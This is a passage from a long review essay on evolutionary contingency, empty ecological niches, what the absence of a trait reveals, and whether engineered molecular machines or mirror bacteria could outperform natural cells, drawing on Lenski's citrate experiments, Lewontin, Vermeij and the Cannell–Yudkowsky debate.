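The citrate flasks met several of the forward argument's conditions unusually well. The niche was open from the start and stayed open, no other species competed for it, and the genome already contained the gene for a suitable transporter. Even so, eleven of the twelve populations went decades without using the citrate as food. *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* (Leiby, Harcombe and Marx, 2012) found that three of them had come to depend on citrate, but only to obtain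 iron while they grew on glucose.

*E. coli* can evolve to live on citrate in oxygen, but a biologist who saw only those eleven flasks could easily conclude that it can't, or that doing so isn't worthwhile. The first version of the ability brought almost no benefit, though the benefit was large once the ability had improved. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, grew citrate users in medium with citrate as the only food, and found that they adapted quickly but remained poorly suited to it.

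The forward argument is stronger when applied to many populations. Suppose each flask had a 1 in 12 chance of producing successful citrate users within 65,000 generations. With 50 flasks, the chance of at least one success would be about 99%, although any particular flask would probably fail. In nature, the descendants of one successful population might then spread to the others. Isolating the flasks prevented this, so the experiment probably understates how readily a widespread species would fill such a niche.

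The founding rate in the successful flask also changed as the bacteria evolved. It first fell, because adaptation to glucose made citrate use harmful, and then rose again. Selection caused both changes without favouring citrate use itself. To estimate how long a niche will stay empty, a biologist may therefore need to know how adaptation to the current niche is changing the chance of entering the new one.

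### What other replay experiments found

Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 studies of 17 species, including bacteria, viruses, algae and yeast. They distinguish three study designs, and some studies use more than one.

| Design | How it works | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel replay | Identical populations evolve under the same conditions | 35 |
| Analytic replay | Evolution restarts from several points in one population's past | 5 |
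| Historical difference | Populations with different pasts evolve under the same conditions | 14 |

Populations that start out identical usually improve in similar ways, but researchers find more differences the closer they look. All twelve of Lenski's populations became much fitter on glucose and evolved larger cells, and beneficial mutations often affected the same genes. But the exact mutations were rarely the same, and the populations differed considerably in how well they could live on other foods. Differences that have no effect in the present environment can therefore determine which populations can live in a new one.

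Selection sometimes erases the effects of history. In one experiment, researchers took a clone from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved its descendants to maltose, another sugar. At first the populations differed widely in fitness on maltose, but after 1,000 generations most of the difference had disappeared. Other experiments found more lasting effects. Two closely related types of a virus differed sharply in how much they could still improve, and five identical populations of algae evolved two very different responses to extra carbon dioxide. Across the experiments surveyed, populations converged less under selection when they had been separated for longer or had lived in more different environments.

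An early disadvantage can also lead to a better result. In another of Lenski's populations, a lineage that was initially less fit than its rival eventually replaced it. When researchers replayed the contest, the same lineage tended to win because it was more likely to acquire highly beneficial mutations. The outcome was fairly repeatable, but a biologist who measured only current fitness would have predicted the wrong winner.

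Newer studies differ on how much history matters. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that populations of bacteria that had exhausted their food evolved very similarly, even though many mutations were useful only after earlier ones, so evolution depended on past changes but was still fairly predictable. By contrast, *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* finds that how bacteria adapt to heat depends on the genotype they start with. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025), in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, conclude that a population's past can restrict its ability to split into different types, even where the environment offers more than one place to live.

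Laboratory replays are a limited test of Gould's claim about the whole history of life, because most last weeks or years, begin with one species and use a simple environment. They are more informative about whether a population will exploit a particular food than about whether animals would evolve again.

### Counting independent origins

Convergence provides evidence on a much longer timescale. The simplest approach is to count how many times a trait has evolved:

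- Sabre teeth evolved at least five times in mammals, according to Blount, Lenski and Losos. They count three origins in the Carnivora (the order that includes cats and dogs), one in the creodonts, an extinct group of meat-eaters, and one among South American marsupials.
- Powered flight evolved separately in insects, birds and bats. The extinct pterosaurs bring the total to at least four.
- A rotating flagellum, the tail with which many microbes swim, evolved separately in bacteria and archaea, the two main groups of simple cells. Conway Morris discusses this case in a later article, *Evolution* (2010).

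These counts show that none of the three traits was a unique accident, but not that the traits were inevitable. Biologists tend to notice convergence after it has happened, and they rarely know how many lineages faced similar conditions without evolving the same trait. Five origins of sabre teeth would be strong evidence of inevitability if six lineages had had the opportunity, but weak evidence if 500 had. Other traits arose only once, as a later section discusses.

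The counts also depend on what qualifies as the same trait. The wings of birds, bats and insects differ in structure and in how they produce lift. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both extract grubs from wood, but the woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, thin finger. Blount, Lenski and Losos use them as an example of divergence because the same role led to different bodies. The role matters more than the body for the forward argument, so the two animals support it.

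New Zealand is a harder case for Conway Morris. It has no native land mammals apart from bats, and its ecological communities are unlike those elsewhere, with kiwis, moas, flightless parrots and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground. If environments strongly determined which organisms evolve, we would expect New Zealand's species to be more like those of other temperate lands. The islands show that the available ancestors can greatly affect what fills a niche, even though the birds and bats may have taken over some of the roles that other mammals have elsewhere.

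### Why convergence among relatives is weaker evidence

Close relatives are likely to evolve in the same direction because of their shared biology, as Losos argued about *Anolis* lizards. The lizards' convergence may therefore reflect common inheritance as much as the demands of the niche. The philosopher Russell Powell develops this objection in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). The lizards' repeated evolution is much stronger evidence of how anoles tend to evolve on islands than of how any animal would evolve there.

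The objection weakens the evidence from some of the counts above. All the sabre-toothed animals were mammals that inherited canine teeth from a common ancestor, so sabre teeth evolved five times from the same starting material. The wings of birds, bats and pterosaurs all evolved from a forelimb inherited from a common ancestor. Insect wings evolved from a different structure, so flight in both insects and vertebrates is stronger evidence that flight is widely accessible than another flying vertebrate would be.

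Shared genes can influence evolution even in distantly related species. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, surveyed known genetic differences in animals, plants and yeasts and found that similar traits had often evolved through independent mutations in the same genes. This makes evolution more predictable given the genes that organisms already have, but it does not show that life with different genes would evolve in the same way. Blount, Lenski and Losos add that convergence involves the same gene more often in close relatives, as expected if shared history contributes.

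Blount's thesis adds that if history has left a lineage with only a few possible outcomes, the lineage may keep producing them even though the environment would allow many others. Gabriel Yedid and Graham Bell observed this in an experiment with digital organisms. Populations without a prior history evolved towards many different well-adapted forms, but became more restricted to particular forms as they accumulated history. Repetition is therefore evidence for the power of selection only if the repeated outcome is the best one available, or if it evolves from very different starting points.

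Sticklebacks in Canadian lakes, which Blount also describes, show both effects of history. Marine sticklebacks colonised the lakes within the last 12,000 years, and many of the new populations lost much of their bony armour. The same gene variant spread in each of these populations. Their marine ancestors already carried it, so the loss of armour did not depend on a new mutation.

In a few lakes, the sticklebacks also split into two forms, one living near the bottom and the other in open water. J. D. McPhail noticed that these lakes had the same kind of environment as lakes with only one form, and later found that they were the ones the sea had flooded a second time, 1,500 to 2,000 years after the first flood. Genetic evidence is consistent with the second flood bringing a new wave of colonists, which made the split possible. If so, lakes that the sea flooded only once may also have had room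 for a second form.

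## Are there empty niches, and why do they stay empty?

A lake with one form of stickleback may have room for a second, but biologists disagree about what such a claim means because they define "niche" differently. A niche defined as part of the environment can exist before anything lives in it. If a niche is instead defined by the species that occupies it, an empty niche is a contradiction, and "evolution fills every niche" is true by definition.

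### Place, role or range of conditions

The zoologist Joseph Grinnell was the first ecologist to make much use of the word "niche". For him a niche was the smallest unit of habitat, with room for only one species. In 1924 he gave an early version of the forward argument, writing that when a niche falls vacant, "nature hastens to supply an occupant". Justus (2019), in *Ecological Theory and the Superfluous Niche*, contrasts Grinnell's definition with Charles Elton's from 1927, in which a niche is an animal's role in its community, mainly what it eats and what eats it. Elton wanted ecologists who see a badger to think of its position in the community, as people do when they say "there goes the vicar". A role can be as broad as eating small mammals, and several species can share it, or none may fill it.

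In 1957 G. Evelyn Hutchinson defined the niche as a range of conditions. Suppose a fish can survive in water between 10 and 25 °C and can eat prey between 1 and 5 millimetres long. On a graph of temperature against prey size, those limits form a rectangle, and each further requirement adds another axis. The region in which the species could persist without competitors is its *fundamental niche*, and the part it keeps when competitors are present is its *realised niche*. *Evolution of the Ecological Niche* (Holt, 2014) similarly describes the niche as the range of environments within which a species persists.

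Justus points out that Hutchinson's definition rules out vacant niches, because without a species nothing marks the boundaries of the region, though Hutchinson sometimes wrote as if niches could be empty. The definition is less of a problem for species that already exist somewhere. A Pacific snake, for example, has a fundamental niche, and conditions in the Atlantic may fall within it. For an organism that exists nowhere, biologists can still ask where it would survive, but they need some reason to think that the organism is feasible.

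Wakil and Justus (2022) argue in *The 'niche' in niche-based theorizing* that ecology does not need the word "niche", because its best-known "niche" models work without it. One can still describe a vacancy without the word, as a place where a certain organism is absent but would increase if a few were released there. Anyone who claims that a vacancy exists has to specify the organism, the place and whether competitors are present.

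### The grass-eating snake

The best-known objection to empty niches is that they are too easy to invent. Lewontin (1978) observed in *Adaptation* that no animal crawls on the ground, lays eggs, eats grass and lives for several years, so there are no grass-eating snakes, even though snakes live in the grass. Any real animal's niche can be turned into an empty one by adding another arbitrary requirement. Lewontin argued that the concept explains and predicts nothing unless there is some natural way to divide the world into niches.

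In a later essay, *Four Complications in Understanding the Evolutionary Process*, Lewontin added that almost the whole range of imaginable organisms is empty, and that we should expect this. If organisms differed in only 30 characters, each with ten possible states, there would be 10³⁰ combinations. In his 1978 article, Lewontin guessed that at least two billion species have appeared since the Cambrian began. Two billion species could fill at most one combination in 5 × 10²⁰. Most missing organisms therefore need no special explanation, because only a tiny fraction of possible organisms have had time to evolve.

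Defenders of the concept reply that a vacancy involves an unused opportunity as well as a missing organism. *Vacant niches in nature, ecology, and evolutionary theory* (Lekevičius, 2009) defines vacant niches as potentially usable resources that no organism uses. By this definition, the lack of grass-eating snakes does not leave a niche vacant, because many other animals eat grass. *Vacant Niches and the Possible Operation of Natural Laws in Ecosystems* (Rohde, 2008) also defends the term, arguing that it draws attention to how far nature is from being full. Rohde's broader definition says that a habitat has vacant niches if more species could live there than do now, so a grass-eating snake might qualify if it could live alongside the existing grazers.

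Lewontin accepted part of this reply. He wrote that before organisms colonised the land and the air, there were clearly ways of living that nothing had exploited. He thought biologists could explain these colonisations only if they could describe the opportunity from physical principles, before any organism took it. The citrate in Lenski's flasks meets this requirement because biologists know from chemistry that it contains usable energy, but the grass-eating snake does not, because Lewontin arrived at it by combining the features of a snake with the diet of a cow.

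### Organisms that make their own niches

Lewontin's other objection was that organisms help create the conditions they live in, which biologists now call *niche construction*. Trees change the soil by dropping leaves and putting down roots. The phoebe, an American bird, makes dried grass an important part of its environment by building nests from it.

Earthworms are a more striking example. They produce large amounts of dilute urine, which should make them dry out on land. According to *Multiple routes to adaptation*, a page on a website about niche construction, they survive by changing the soil in ways that help them draw in water. The traditional reply is that selection also produced this ability, so niche construction isn't a separate explanation. That may be right about how the ability arose, but a biologist who measured only unworked soil could still wrongly conclude that such an animal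 would die there.

Because of niche construction, the fitness landscape can change as a population moves across it. *Moving away from misleading metaphors*, from the same website, credits Lewontin with the point and compares it to walking on a trampoline. Organisms also create opportunities for others, as when a newly arrived tree provides a new source of food for insects. Lekevičius describes research suggesting that newly evolved organisms have created vacant niches throughout the history of life, as well as filling them. If so, the number of species can keep growing without using up the empty niches.

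Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, take this idea much further. A physicist predicting how a system will change begins with its *phase space*, the set of all states it could be in. They argue that biologists cannot write down such a set for evolution, because evolution keeps changing which features of organisms and their surroundings matter. They conclude that no law determines how life evolves. In their view, existing organisms make new ways of living possible (*enablement*) but do not cause them in the way a physical law would.

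If they are right, nobody can calculate what share of all possible niches life has filled, because there is no fixed total. Biologists can still identify particular empty niches. For example, they can recognise that bacteria are not eating a food that is available now, even if they cannot list every food that might become available later.

### How could anyone show that a niche is empty?

One way to look for empty niches is to compare similar places. Lekevičius describes John Lawton's study of insects that feed on bracken, a fern that grows in both Britain and the south-western United States. British species chew the fern, suck its juices, tunnel inside it or cause swellings called galls. Lawton found no gall-formers on the American bracken and less variety in the other groups, and inferred that American insects were not using the plant fully. The British insects show that these ways of living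 are possible, but not that they would work in America, where the climate, the fern's chemistry or the insects' enemies may differ.

Rohde used a similar comparison for parasites on the gills of marine fish. Fish of similar size from similar habitats had between 0 and 30 species of parasite. Rohde calculated that parasites use at most 16% of the available niches, but this assumes that every kind of fish could support 30 species. Mouillot (2003) also reports that most parasite communities seem to have many empty niches.

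Rohde's *Key Publications (with abstracts)* also suggests why parasites leave so much space unused. Many of them keep to a small part of the gills even on cold-water fish that have only one or two parasite species, so competition cannot be confining them. Rohde proposes that staying in the same area helps them find mates. A parasite that settled elsewhere might have plenty of food but no partner. Hanson reasoned that a few individuals are enough to try out a new niche, but that argument is less convincing for rare animals that have to mate.

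Attempts to count empty niches in a whole ecosystem are even harder to interpret. Richard Bambach, Andrew Bush and Douglas Erwin classified marine animals by where they live relative to the seabed, how they move and how they feed. With six categories for each, there are 216 possible combinations, and living animals use 92. They think limits on function and energy rule out or handicap many of the rest. The proportion in use also depends on how finely the categories are divided, since seven of each would give 343 combinations. Lekevičius acknowledges that ecologists have not agreed on what a completely full community would look like.

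Introduced species provide a more direct test. In 1981 Daniel Simberloff reviewed 854 successful introductions and found that 678 of them, about four in five, had no effect on the resident species or the structure of their community. Only three cases involved one species excluding another through competition. This suggests that many newcomers found resources that the residents weren't using. But researchers may have missed small effects, and the sample excludes introductions that failed. An introduced species may also thrive because it has left its enemies behind. Lekevičius cites an estimate that such species lose about 75% of the parasites and pathogens they had at home, so they may be using the same resources as the residents but suffering less from disease.

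When no suitable species exists, researchers can try to build one, as they did with the engineered citrate users. Success shows that the opportunity is real, at least for organisms with the same genetic background. However, a laboratory may provide food, protection from enemies or a stable environment that the organism would not have in the wild. Failure is also inconclusive, since the first version may be badly designed or, like Lenski's ancestral strain, lack other mutations it needs. The same test could in principle apply to mirror-image bacteria, which the next section discusses.

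### Why the Atlantic has no sea snakes

About 70 species of sea snake live in the Indian and Pacific Oceans, but none live in the Atlantic. The Florida Museum of Natural History's *Why are there no sea snakes in the Atlantic?* describes the Caribbean as prime habitat and reports the researchers' explanation that the snakes can't get there.

In *Why Are There No Sea Snakes in the Atlantic?*, Lillywhite, Sheehy and colleagues (2018) identify a barrier on each side of the Atlantic. To the east, cold water and a lack of rain associated with the Benguela Current have stopped snakes from spreading around southern Africa from the Indian Ocean. To the west, the Isthmus of Panama had joined North and South America before the only open-ocean species evolved and reached the Pacific coast of Central America. Most sea snake species are young, having evolved between 1 and 8 million years ago, according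 to The Conversation's *There are dozens of sea snake species in the Indian and Pacific*.

These barriers don't explain why Atlantic land snakes never evolved to live in the sea. Lillywhite and colleagues suggest that the past climate of the Coral Triangle, the tropical seas around Indonesia and the Philippines, favoured that transition more than conditions around the Caribbean did.

Another possible explanation is that Atlantic predators or competitors would keep sea snakes out. Eels and other fish may already eat much of the prey the snakes would need. The role, in Elton's sense, might then be taken even if the temperature and habitat suited the snakes. Releasing snakes in the Caribbean would test this, but could harm the animals already there. The evidence for the barriers is good, but the claim that sea snakes would flourish in the Atlantic remains a prediction.

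### Birds that bear live young

No bird bears live young, although live birth has evolved many times in other animals. Vermeij (2015), in *Forbidden phenotypes and the limits of evolution*, calls its absence in birds and turtles an enduring mystery. Flight alone can't be the reason, because bats fly and bear live young. Shared ancestry isn't enough to explain it either, because other egg-laying lineages have evolved live birth. Vermeij agrees with an earlier author who rejected every explanation proposed by then, and does not offer a new one.

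A fitness valley may separate egg-laying birds from live birth. A bird that kept its eggs inside its body for a few extra days would have to carry them, and might lay fewer, long before it gained the full advantages of live birth. Alternatively, laying eggs in a nest may be better for a bird than live birth, particularly when both parents can keep the eggs warm. Biologists could distinguish these explanations by measuring how keeping eggs slightly longer affects survival and the number of young. If each extra day helped, neither explanation would be right.

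A live-bearing bird is also a missing form, but its absence does not necessarily mean that a niche is empty. It might eat the same food in the same places as egg-laying birds, so the lack of such a bird does not show that any resource is going unused.

### Animals on wheels

No animal travels on wheels. Vermeij suggests that nature has too little flat, even ground for wheels to be useful, and that a part that turns endlessly on an axle may be hard for a growing body to build. Some animals come close. Certain spiders, caterpillars and mantis shrimp larvae curl up and roll away from enemies, and some beetles have a screw-like joint in their legs. The flagella of microbes show that living things can have rotating parts, at least on a very small scale.

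Human vehicles show that wheels can work at the size of large animals, but not that an animal would benefit from them, because people also build roads, a form of niche construction. Vermeij's two suggestions lead to different predictions. If rough ground is the main obstacle, a wheeled robot navigating natural terrain on its own should usually do worse than one with legs. If growth is the main obstacle, wheeled robots should do well in some natural places, such as salt flats, even though no animal there has wheels.

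### Places with no life at all

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has discussed habitats that could support life but contain none. He considers them rare on Earth today. One possible example is rock that the heat of an asteroid impact has sterilised. Once the rock cools, it may be habitable again before any microbe reaches it. A planet could also have suitable conditions everywhere and remain uninhabited because life never began there.

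The obvious test for an empty niche is to add microbes to a sample and see whether they grow, but the result depends on choosing the right microbes. Testing for existing life is no easier. Lewontin described how Mars probes mixed soil with a nutrient solution suited to microbes from Earth. The mixture quickly gave off carbon dioxide, then stopped. Lewontin thought either an unfamiliar organism had grown and poisoned itself, or the soil had caused an unexpected chemical reaction. He used the episode to show that it is hard to define a niche without already knowing the organism.

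### Vermeij's forbidden phenotypes

Vermeij discusses 32 "forbidden phenotypes", forms that seem to make functional sense but have never evolved in some large group or habitat, or have evolved there only in very limited circumstances. Vermeij considers only wheeled transport to be missing from the whole tree of life. Nearly all the others are missing only from particular groups or environments. The table gives some examples.

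| Missing form | Vermeij's explanation |
|---|---|
| Photosynthetic plankton that floats in the air | Air has too low a density and too few nutrients |
| Leaf-eating bats | A digestive system for leaves is too heavy for powerful, sustained flight |
| Mammals that specialise in eating carcasses | Searching widely on the ground takes too much energy, and soaring birds are better at finding carcasses |
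| Woody mosses | Mosses transport water poorly and are weak competitors |
| Plant-eating snakes | Snakes may have trouble forming a stable partnership with bacteria that digest plants |
| Gelatinous plankton in fresh water, apart from two rare groups | Lakes may be too small, and the animals may be unable to travel between them |
| Insects that suck the juices of freshwater plants | None |

Vermeij concludes that most of these absences reflect limits on an animal's or plant's time and energy, and that no constraint is absolute. Such limits are a plausible explanation for the absence of activities that use a lot of energy, such as flight, but many of the explanations are untested, and Vermeij admits that several absences remain unexplained. The list also depends on what biologists think to look for, which may bias it because, as Orgogozo points out, people imagine missing organisms by recombining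 or modifying things they already know.

The fossil record gives a stronger reason to doubt that a missing form is impossible. Vermeij lists at least 35 kinds of phenotype that had not evolved by the Late Ordovician, about 450 million years ago, but did later. They include roots, flight, pollination by animals and warm-blooded bodies. A biologist at that time who concluded from their absence that they were impossible would have been wrong about all of them.

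But some of the 35 niches did not exist yet, so they could not have been empty. There could be no pollinators before there were plants to pollinate, and many of the later forms depended on relationships between species that had not yet evolved. Evolution first had to create these opportunities. The Ordovician biologist who saw that pollination was not yet worthwhile would have been wrong to infer that it never would be.

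### Five explanations for a vacancy

A way of living may be absent because it is physically impossible, because it is possible but inferior, because no series of viable steps leads to it, because existing species block it, or because evolution has not reached it yet. More than one of these reasons may apply, and which ones apply can change with the environment.

Biologists disagree about how to describe the cases without viable steps. *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* explains that "developmental constraint" can mean a limit on what selection can achieve or a limit on which variants an organism's development can produce. Vermeij attributes so-called developmental constraints to selection, which removes bodies that function badly. Galis (2018), in *Development and evolutionary constraints in animals*, emphasises development more. One constraint Galis discusses is that specialised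 animal cells cannot divide. Galis attributes such limits to the close connections between parts of development, which make it hard to change one part without disturbing others. Researchers can investigate a particular case by looking at embryos and mutants. If a variant appears and then dies, selection is removing it, but if it never appears even in a very large sample, development may be unable to produce it.

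In the table, the "finished form" is an organism that already lives in the proposed way, whether researchers find it elsewhere or build it.

| Reason for the vacancy | What would distinguish it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | Physics or chemistry shows that no organism could meet its basic needs this way. A single working example would refute the claim. | Photosynthetic plankton that lives permanently in the air |
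| Possible but inferior | The finished form can survive, but it loses to its ancestral form even without rival species and after time to improve. | Wheeled animals on rough ground |
| Unreachable by viable steps | The finished form does better than its ancestral form, but the intermediates die or lose out, or mutation does not produce them. | Live-bearing birds, if longer egg retention is harmful at first |
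| Blocked by incumbents | The finished form or its early stages succeed when researchers remove the incumbent, but fail when it is present. | New wrinkly spreaders in vials that already contain them |
| Not yet reached | The finished form spreads among the residents and a viable route to it exists, but the expected number of founders so far, ΛT, is small. | Sea snakes in the Atlantic, if they could survive there |

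## If evolution never produced something, is it impossible or useless?

An organism may be missing because it is impossible or inferior, but there are other possible explanations. Evolution may have had no route to it, another species may already have occupied its niche, or there may have been too little time. Its absence is still good evidence against its viability if evolution would probably have produced it had it been viable.

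### How much an absence tells us

Suppose someone proposes a new kind of organism. Call it viable if it would survive and spread once it had appeared. Let v be the probability that it is viable, judged before anyone checks whether it exists. Let D be the chance that, if it is viable, evolution would have produced it by now and biologists would have noticed it. An organism that is not viable is sure to be missing. Bayes' theorem therefore gives the probability that a missing organism is viable as

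v(1 − D) / [v(1 − D) + 1 − v].

| Probability of viability beforehand | After the absence, if D is 1% | If D is 50% | If D is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 5.3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 49.7% | 33.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 8.3% |

An organism's absence multiplies the odds that it is viable by 1 − D, where D is the probability that we would have seen it if it were viable. For someone who started at 50%, the absence lowers the probability of viability to about 1% if D is 99%, but only to about 49.7% if D is 1%. If biologists can estimate the founding rate Λ and would notice the organism, 1 − D is exp(−ΛT), the chance that a usable niche is still empty after time T.

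Suppose again that each of Lenski's twelve flasks had a 1 in 12 chance of producing successful citrate users. An observer who initially put the probability that *E. coli* could live on citrate in oxygen at 50% should have lowered it to about 28% after seeing eleven flasks without citrate users. Those eleven flasks would have been real evidence of impossibility, but far from proof.

If we doubt that evolution could reach an organism through viable steps, we can infer less from its absence, however much time evolution has had. Suppose there is a 10% chance that no series of viable steps leads to the organism. D then can't exceed 90%, so the absence can lower a probability of 50% to about 9% but no further. Adding more populations doesn't help either, because if no such series exists, none of them can evolve the organism. Thousands of bird species lay eggs, but if they all inherited the same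 obstacle to live birth, they provide little more evidence than one species would.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

People often apply the backward argument to the human body. If a drug could safely improve memory, it seems odd that evolution has not already given us better memories. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call this the *evolutionary optimality challenge*. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should be able to answer the question "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They describe three kinds of satisfactory answer.

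The first is that trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. When food was scarce, a more active brain might have done our ancestors more harm than good. Many people now have more food than they need, so a treatment that increased mental energy by burning extra calories could be worthwhile. Stimulants that reduce sleep are harder to defend this way, because sleep has functions besides saving energy.

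The second is that people value things other than fitness. Contraception lets people separate sex from reproduction, which many of them want and which selection would not normally favour. A drug might make people more compassionate, which could have lowered our ancestors' fitness, for instance by making them more likely to spare enemies who later returned. We might accept that effect, or even welcome it. But Bostrom and Sandberg add that if nobody can explain how an enhancement would have lowered fitness, it may have an unnoticed harmful side effect.

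The third explanation is that evolution could not produce the trait, or had not yet done so. Adding two carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes more than 6.1 electronvolts, about 20 times the energy released under standard conditions by splitting one molecule of ATP, the compound that powers most work in cells. Animals are therefore very unlikely to evolve diamond tooth enamel, however useful it might be. This explanation is incomplete if evolution could have achieved the same benefit with another material.

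The appendix may illustrate a fitness valley. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that losing it would have raised our ancestors' fitness, because appendicitis was often fatal. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may oppose shrinking it gradually. A surgeon can avoid this problem by removing the whole organ at once. The example is plausible but uncertain, since the appendix also has some immune function.

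Evolution can fail to produce something for lack of time, even when every step is beneficial. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years in humans, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. They call the mutation recessive, meaning it helps only people with two copies, but their figure fits a mutation that helps people with a single copy. A recessive one would take about 10 million generations under random mating, which makes their point much stronger.

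A good answer to the challenge lowers D, so the trait's absence counts for less, but it doesn't raise v. An enhancement can fail in a clinical trial even if we have an excellent explanation for why it never evolved.

### Could engineered machines outperform cells?

If evolution has brought cells close to the limits of physics, engineers have little room to do better. Cannell (2023) makes this argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that a sufficiently capable AI could design self-copying molecular machines far superior to living cells. Cannell argues that cells are already *Pareto-optimal* in their use of energy, meaning that no feasible alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. Cannell also argues that energy is the main constraint on anything that copies itself at that scale.

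*E. coli* gives off impressively little heat when it copies itself, less than six times the minimum that the physicist Jeremy England calculated in 2013. That minimum depends on a self-copying system's growth rate, internal entropy and durability. The ratio for *E. coli* is 220 to 42, or about 5.2, and England thought a more accurate estimate of the minimum might bring the bacterium closer to it. The minimum is higher for systems that fall apart more slowly, so a machine made of something tougher than protein would have to give off more heat, other things being equal.

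Cells can also be compared with *Landauer's limit*, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Splitting one ATP molecule in a living cell releases roughly 30 times as much, and a cell uses at least that amount to add one letter, which carries two bits, to an RNA copy of a gene. Defenders of the cell's efficiency reply that an operation at the limit would be very unreliable, and that any machine would need considerably more energy to copy information accurately.

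Cells are therefore very efficient, but Cannell's statement that they "operate directly at thermodynamic efficiency limits" goes too far. Even if cells used as little energy as physics allows, they might not be Pareto-optimal, because a machine that used the same energy and copied itself faster would be an improvement. And if cells were Pareto-optimal, engineers could still choose a different trade-off. One commenter on the post observed that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet flies faster and carries passengers.

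In a passage that Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky accepts that ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, may be close to 100% efficient. He attributes this to its great age and its importance to all metabolism, and expects newer structures, such as brains, to be much further from the limits of efficiency. Cannell disputes his figures for the brain.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, sets out the opposing case more fully. It argues that evolution has trouble reaching designs that are far from existing ones or that need several changes at once. A molecular arm that places individual atoms, for instance, might be useless until complete. The supplement also argues that proteins are a weak building material. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are tens or hundreds of times weaker than the bonds in iron or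 diamond. Weak forces make proteins easier to evolve, because a small change is more likely to produce a slightly different structure that still works. If so, evolution uses protein partly because it is easy to modify, and an engineer need not choose a material for that reason.

In 1998, for example, Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell on paper, a tiny diamond or sapphire-like pressure vessel that stores gas at 1,000 atmospheres. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Nobody has built one, and the exact design might not work, according to the supplement. The calculation suggests that blood is far from the physical limit for carrying oxygen, but the device wouldn't have to make copies of itself, as organisms do.

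Wheels are another example. According to the supplement, the only freely rotating wheels in nature are the flagella of microbes and ATP synthase, and wheels are rare because evolution had no route to them. The supplement also notes that some agile robots that can climb over rocks or snow have wheels on the ends of their legs. This is some evidence that wheels could be useful to animals even on rough ground, although the robots also use their legs.

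Other critics doubt the materials or the methods of construction. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* objects that "strength" covers several properties, and that some protein-based materials withstand impacts better than a large diamond crystal. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that controlling individual atoms would require something very much like an enzyme. Enzymes have to bend to work, and nearly all need water, so a machine that needed them might end up resembling a cell. Supporters of molecular machines reply that a rigid arm in a vacuum could put atoms in place without enzymes. Sceptics ask how a machine that copies itself outdoors would maintain the vacuum.

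The energy figures make it unlikely that anyone could build a bacterium that does everything *E. coli* does at the same speed while giving off a hundredth of the heat. They do not rule out better performance at other tasks, and aircraft already carry loads about 10,000 times as heavy as any bird can. It is still unclear whether a machine made of unfamiliar materials could gather its own ingredients, repair itself and reproduce in the wild better than a microbe. The absence of such machines from nature is weak evidence that they are impossible, because D would be low for a design with no useful intermediates. But a low D doesn't show that they are feasible, and the case for them still rests on calculations about parts that nobody has assembled into a working machine.

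### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life mostly uses one form of each. Its proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite form of each molecule. None exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reports that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years.

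Chemistry works the same way for both forms, as long as everything is reversed together. A complete mirror bacterium should therefore work internally much as an ordinary one does. The difficulty for evolution is that a half-reversed bacterium would not. Enzymes bind to other molecules by shape, so a reversed enzyme would generally fail to fit the ordinary molecules around it, just as a left-handed glove doesn't fit a right hand. Mutation also can't reverse an enzyme. It changes the order of the amino acids in a protein, but the cell still builds the protein from left-handed ones.

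Evolution has produced some reversed molecules, such as the right-handed amino acids in bacterial cell walls, which special enzymes make. Each of these can be useful in an otherwise ordinary cell. Reversing the whole cell would mean changing a great many components at once, because a lineage that changed them gradually would die long before the parts matched again. A larger population or more time would hardly improve the chances of crossing such a deep fitness valley.

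Mirror life could also have begun separately, from non-living chemicals. Its absence is weak evidence that this did not happen, or that any such lineage died out early. Today, existing microbes would probably consume the ingredients before a second form of life could get started. We can't infer from any of this how a fully formed mirror bacterium would fare if people made one. D is close to zero for any route that starts from ordinary bacteria, so the absence of mirror bacteria should barely change our estimate of their viability.

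In 2024, a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might thrive and cause serious harm. They argued that the predators, viruses and immune defences that limit ordinary bacteria depend heavily on recognising molecules by shape, so many might work poorly against a mirror organism. Introduced species sometimes spread for a similar reason, having left their natural enemies behind.

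Mirror bacteria might not do well in nature. Much of the food there has the handedness that suits ordinary life, so they might grow slowly or starve. They would also compete with microbes that have adapted to their surroundings over billions of years, and the first version built would probably be fragile. But some nutrients have no handedness, and an organism with few enemies can spread without growing quickly. Researchers can study individual mirror molecules, but they can't safely release a mirror bacterium to see whether it spreads. The warning is therefore a judgement based on how ordinary organisms work. It may be wrong, but the possible harm is large enough to justify caution.

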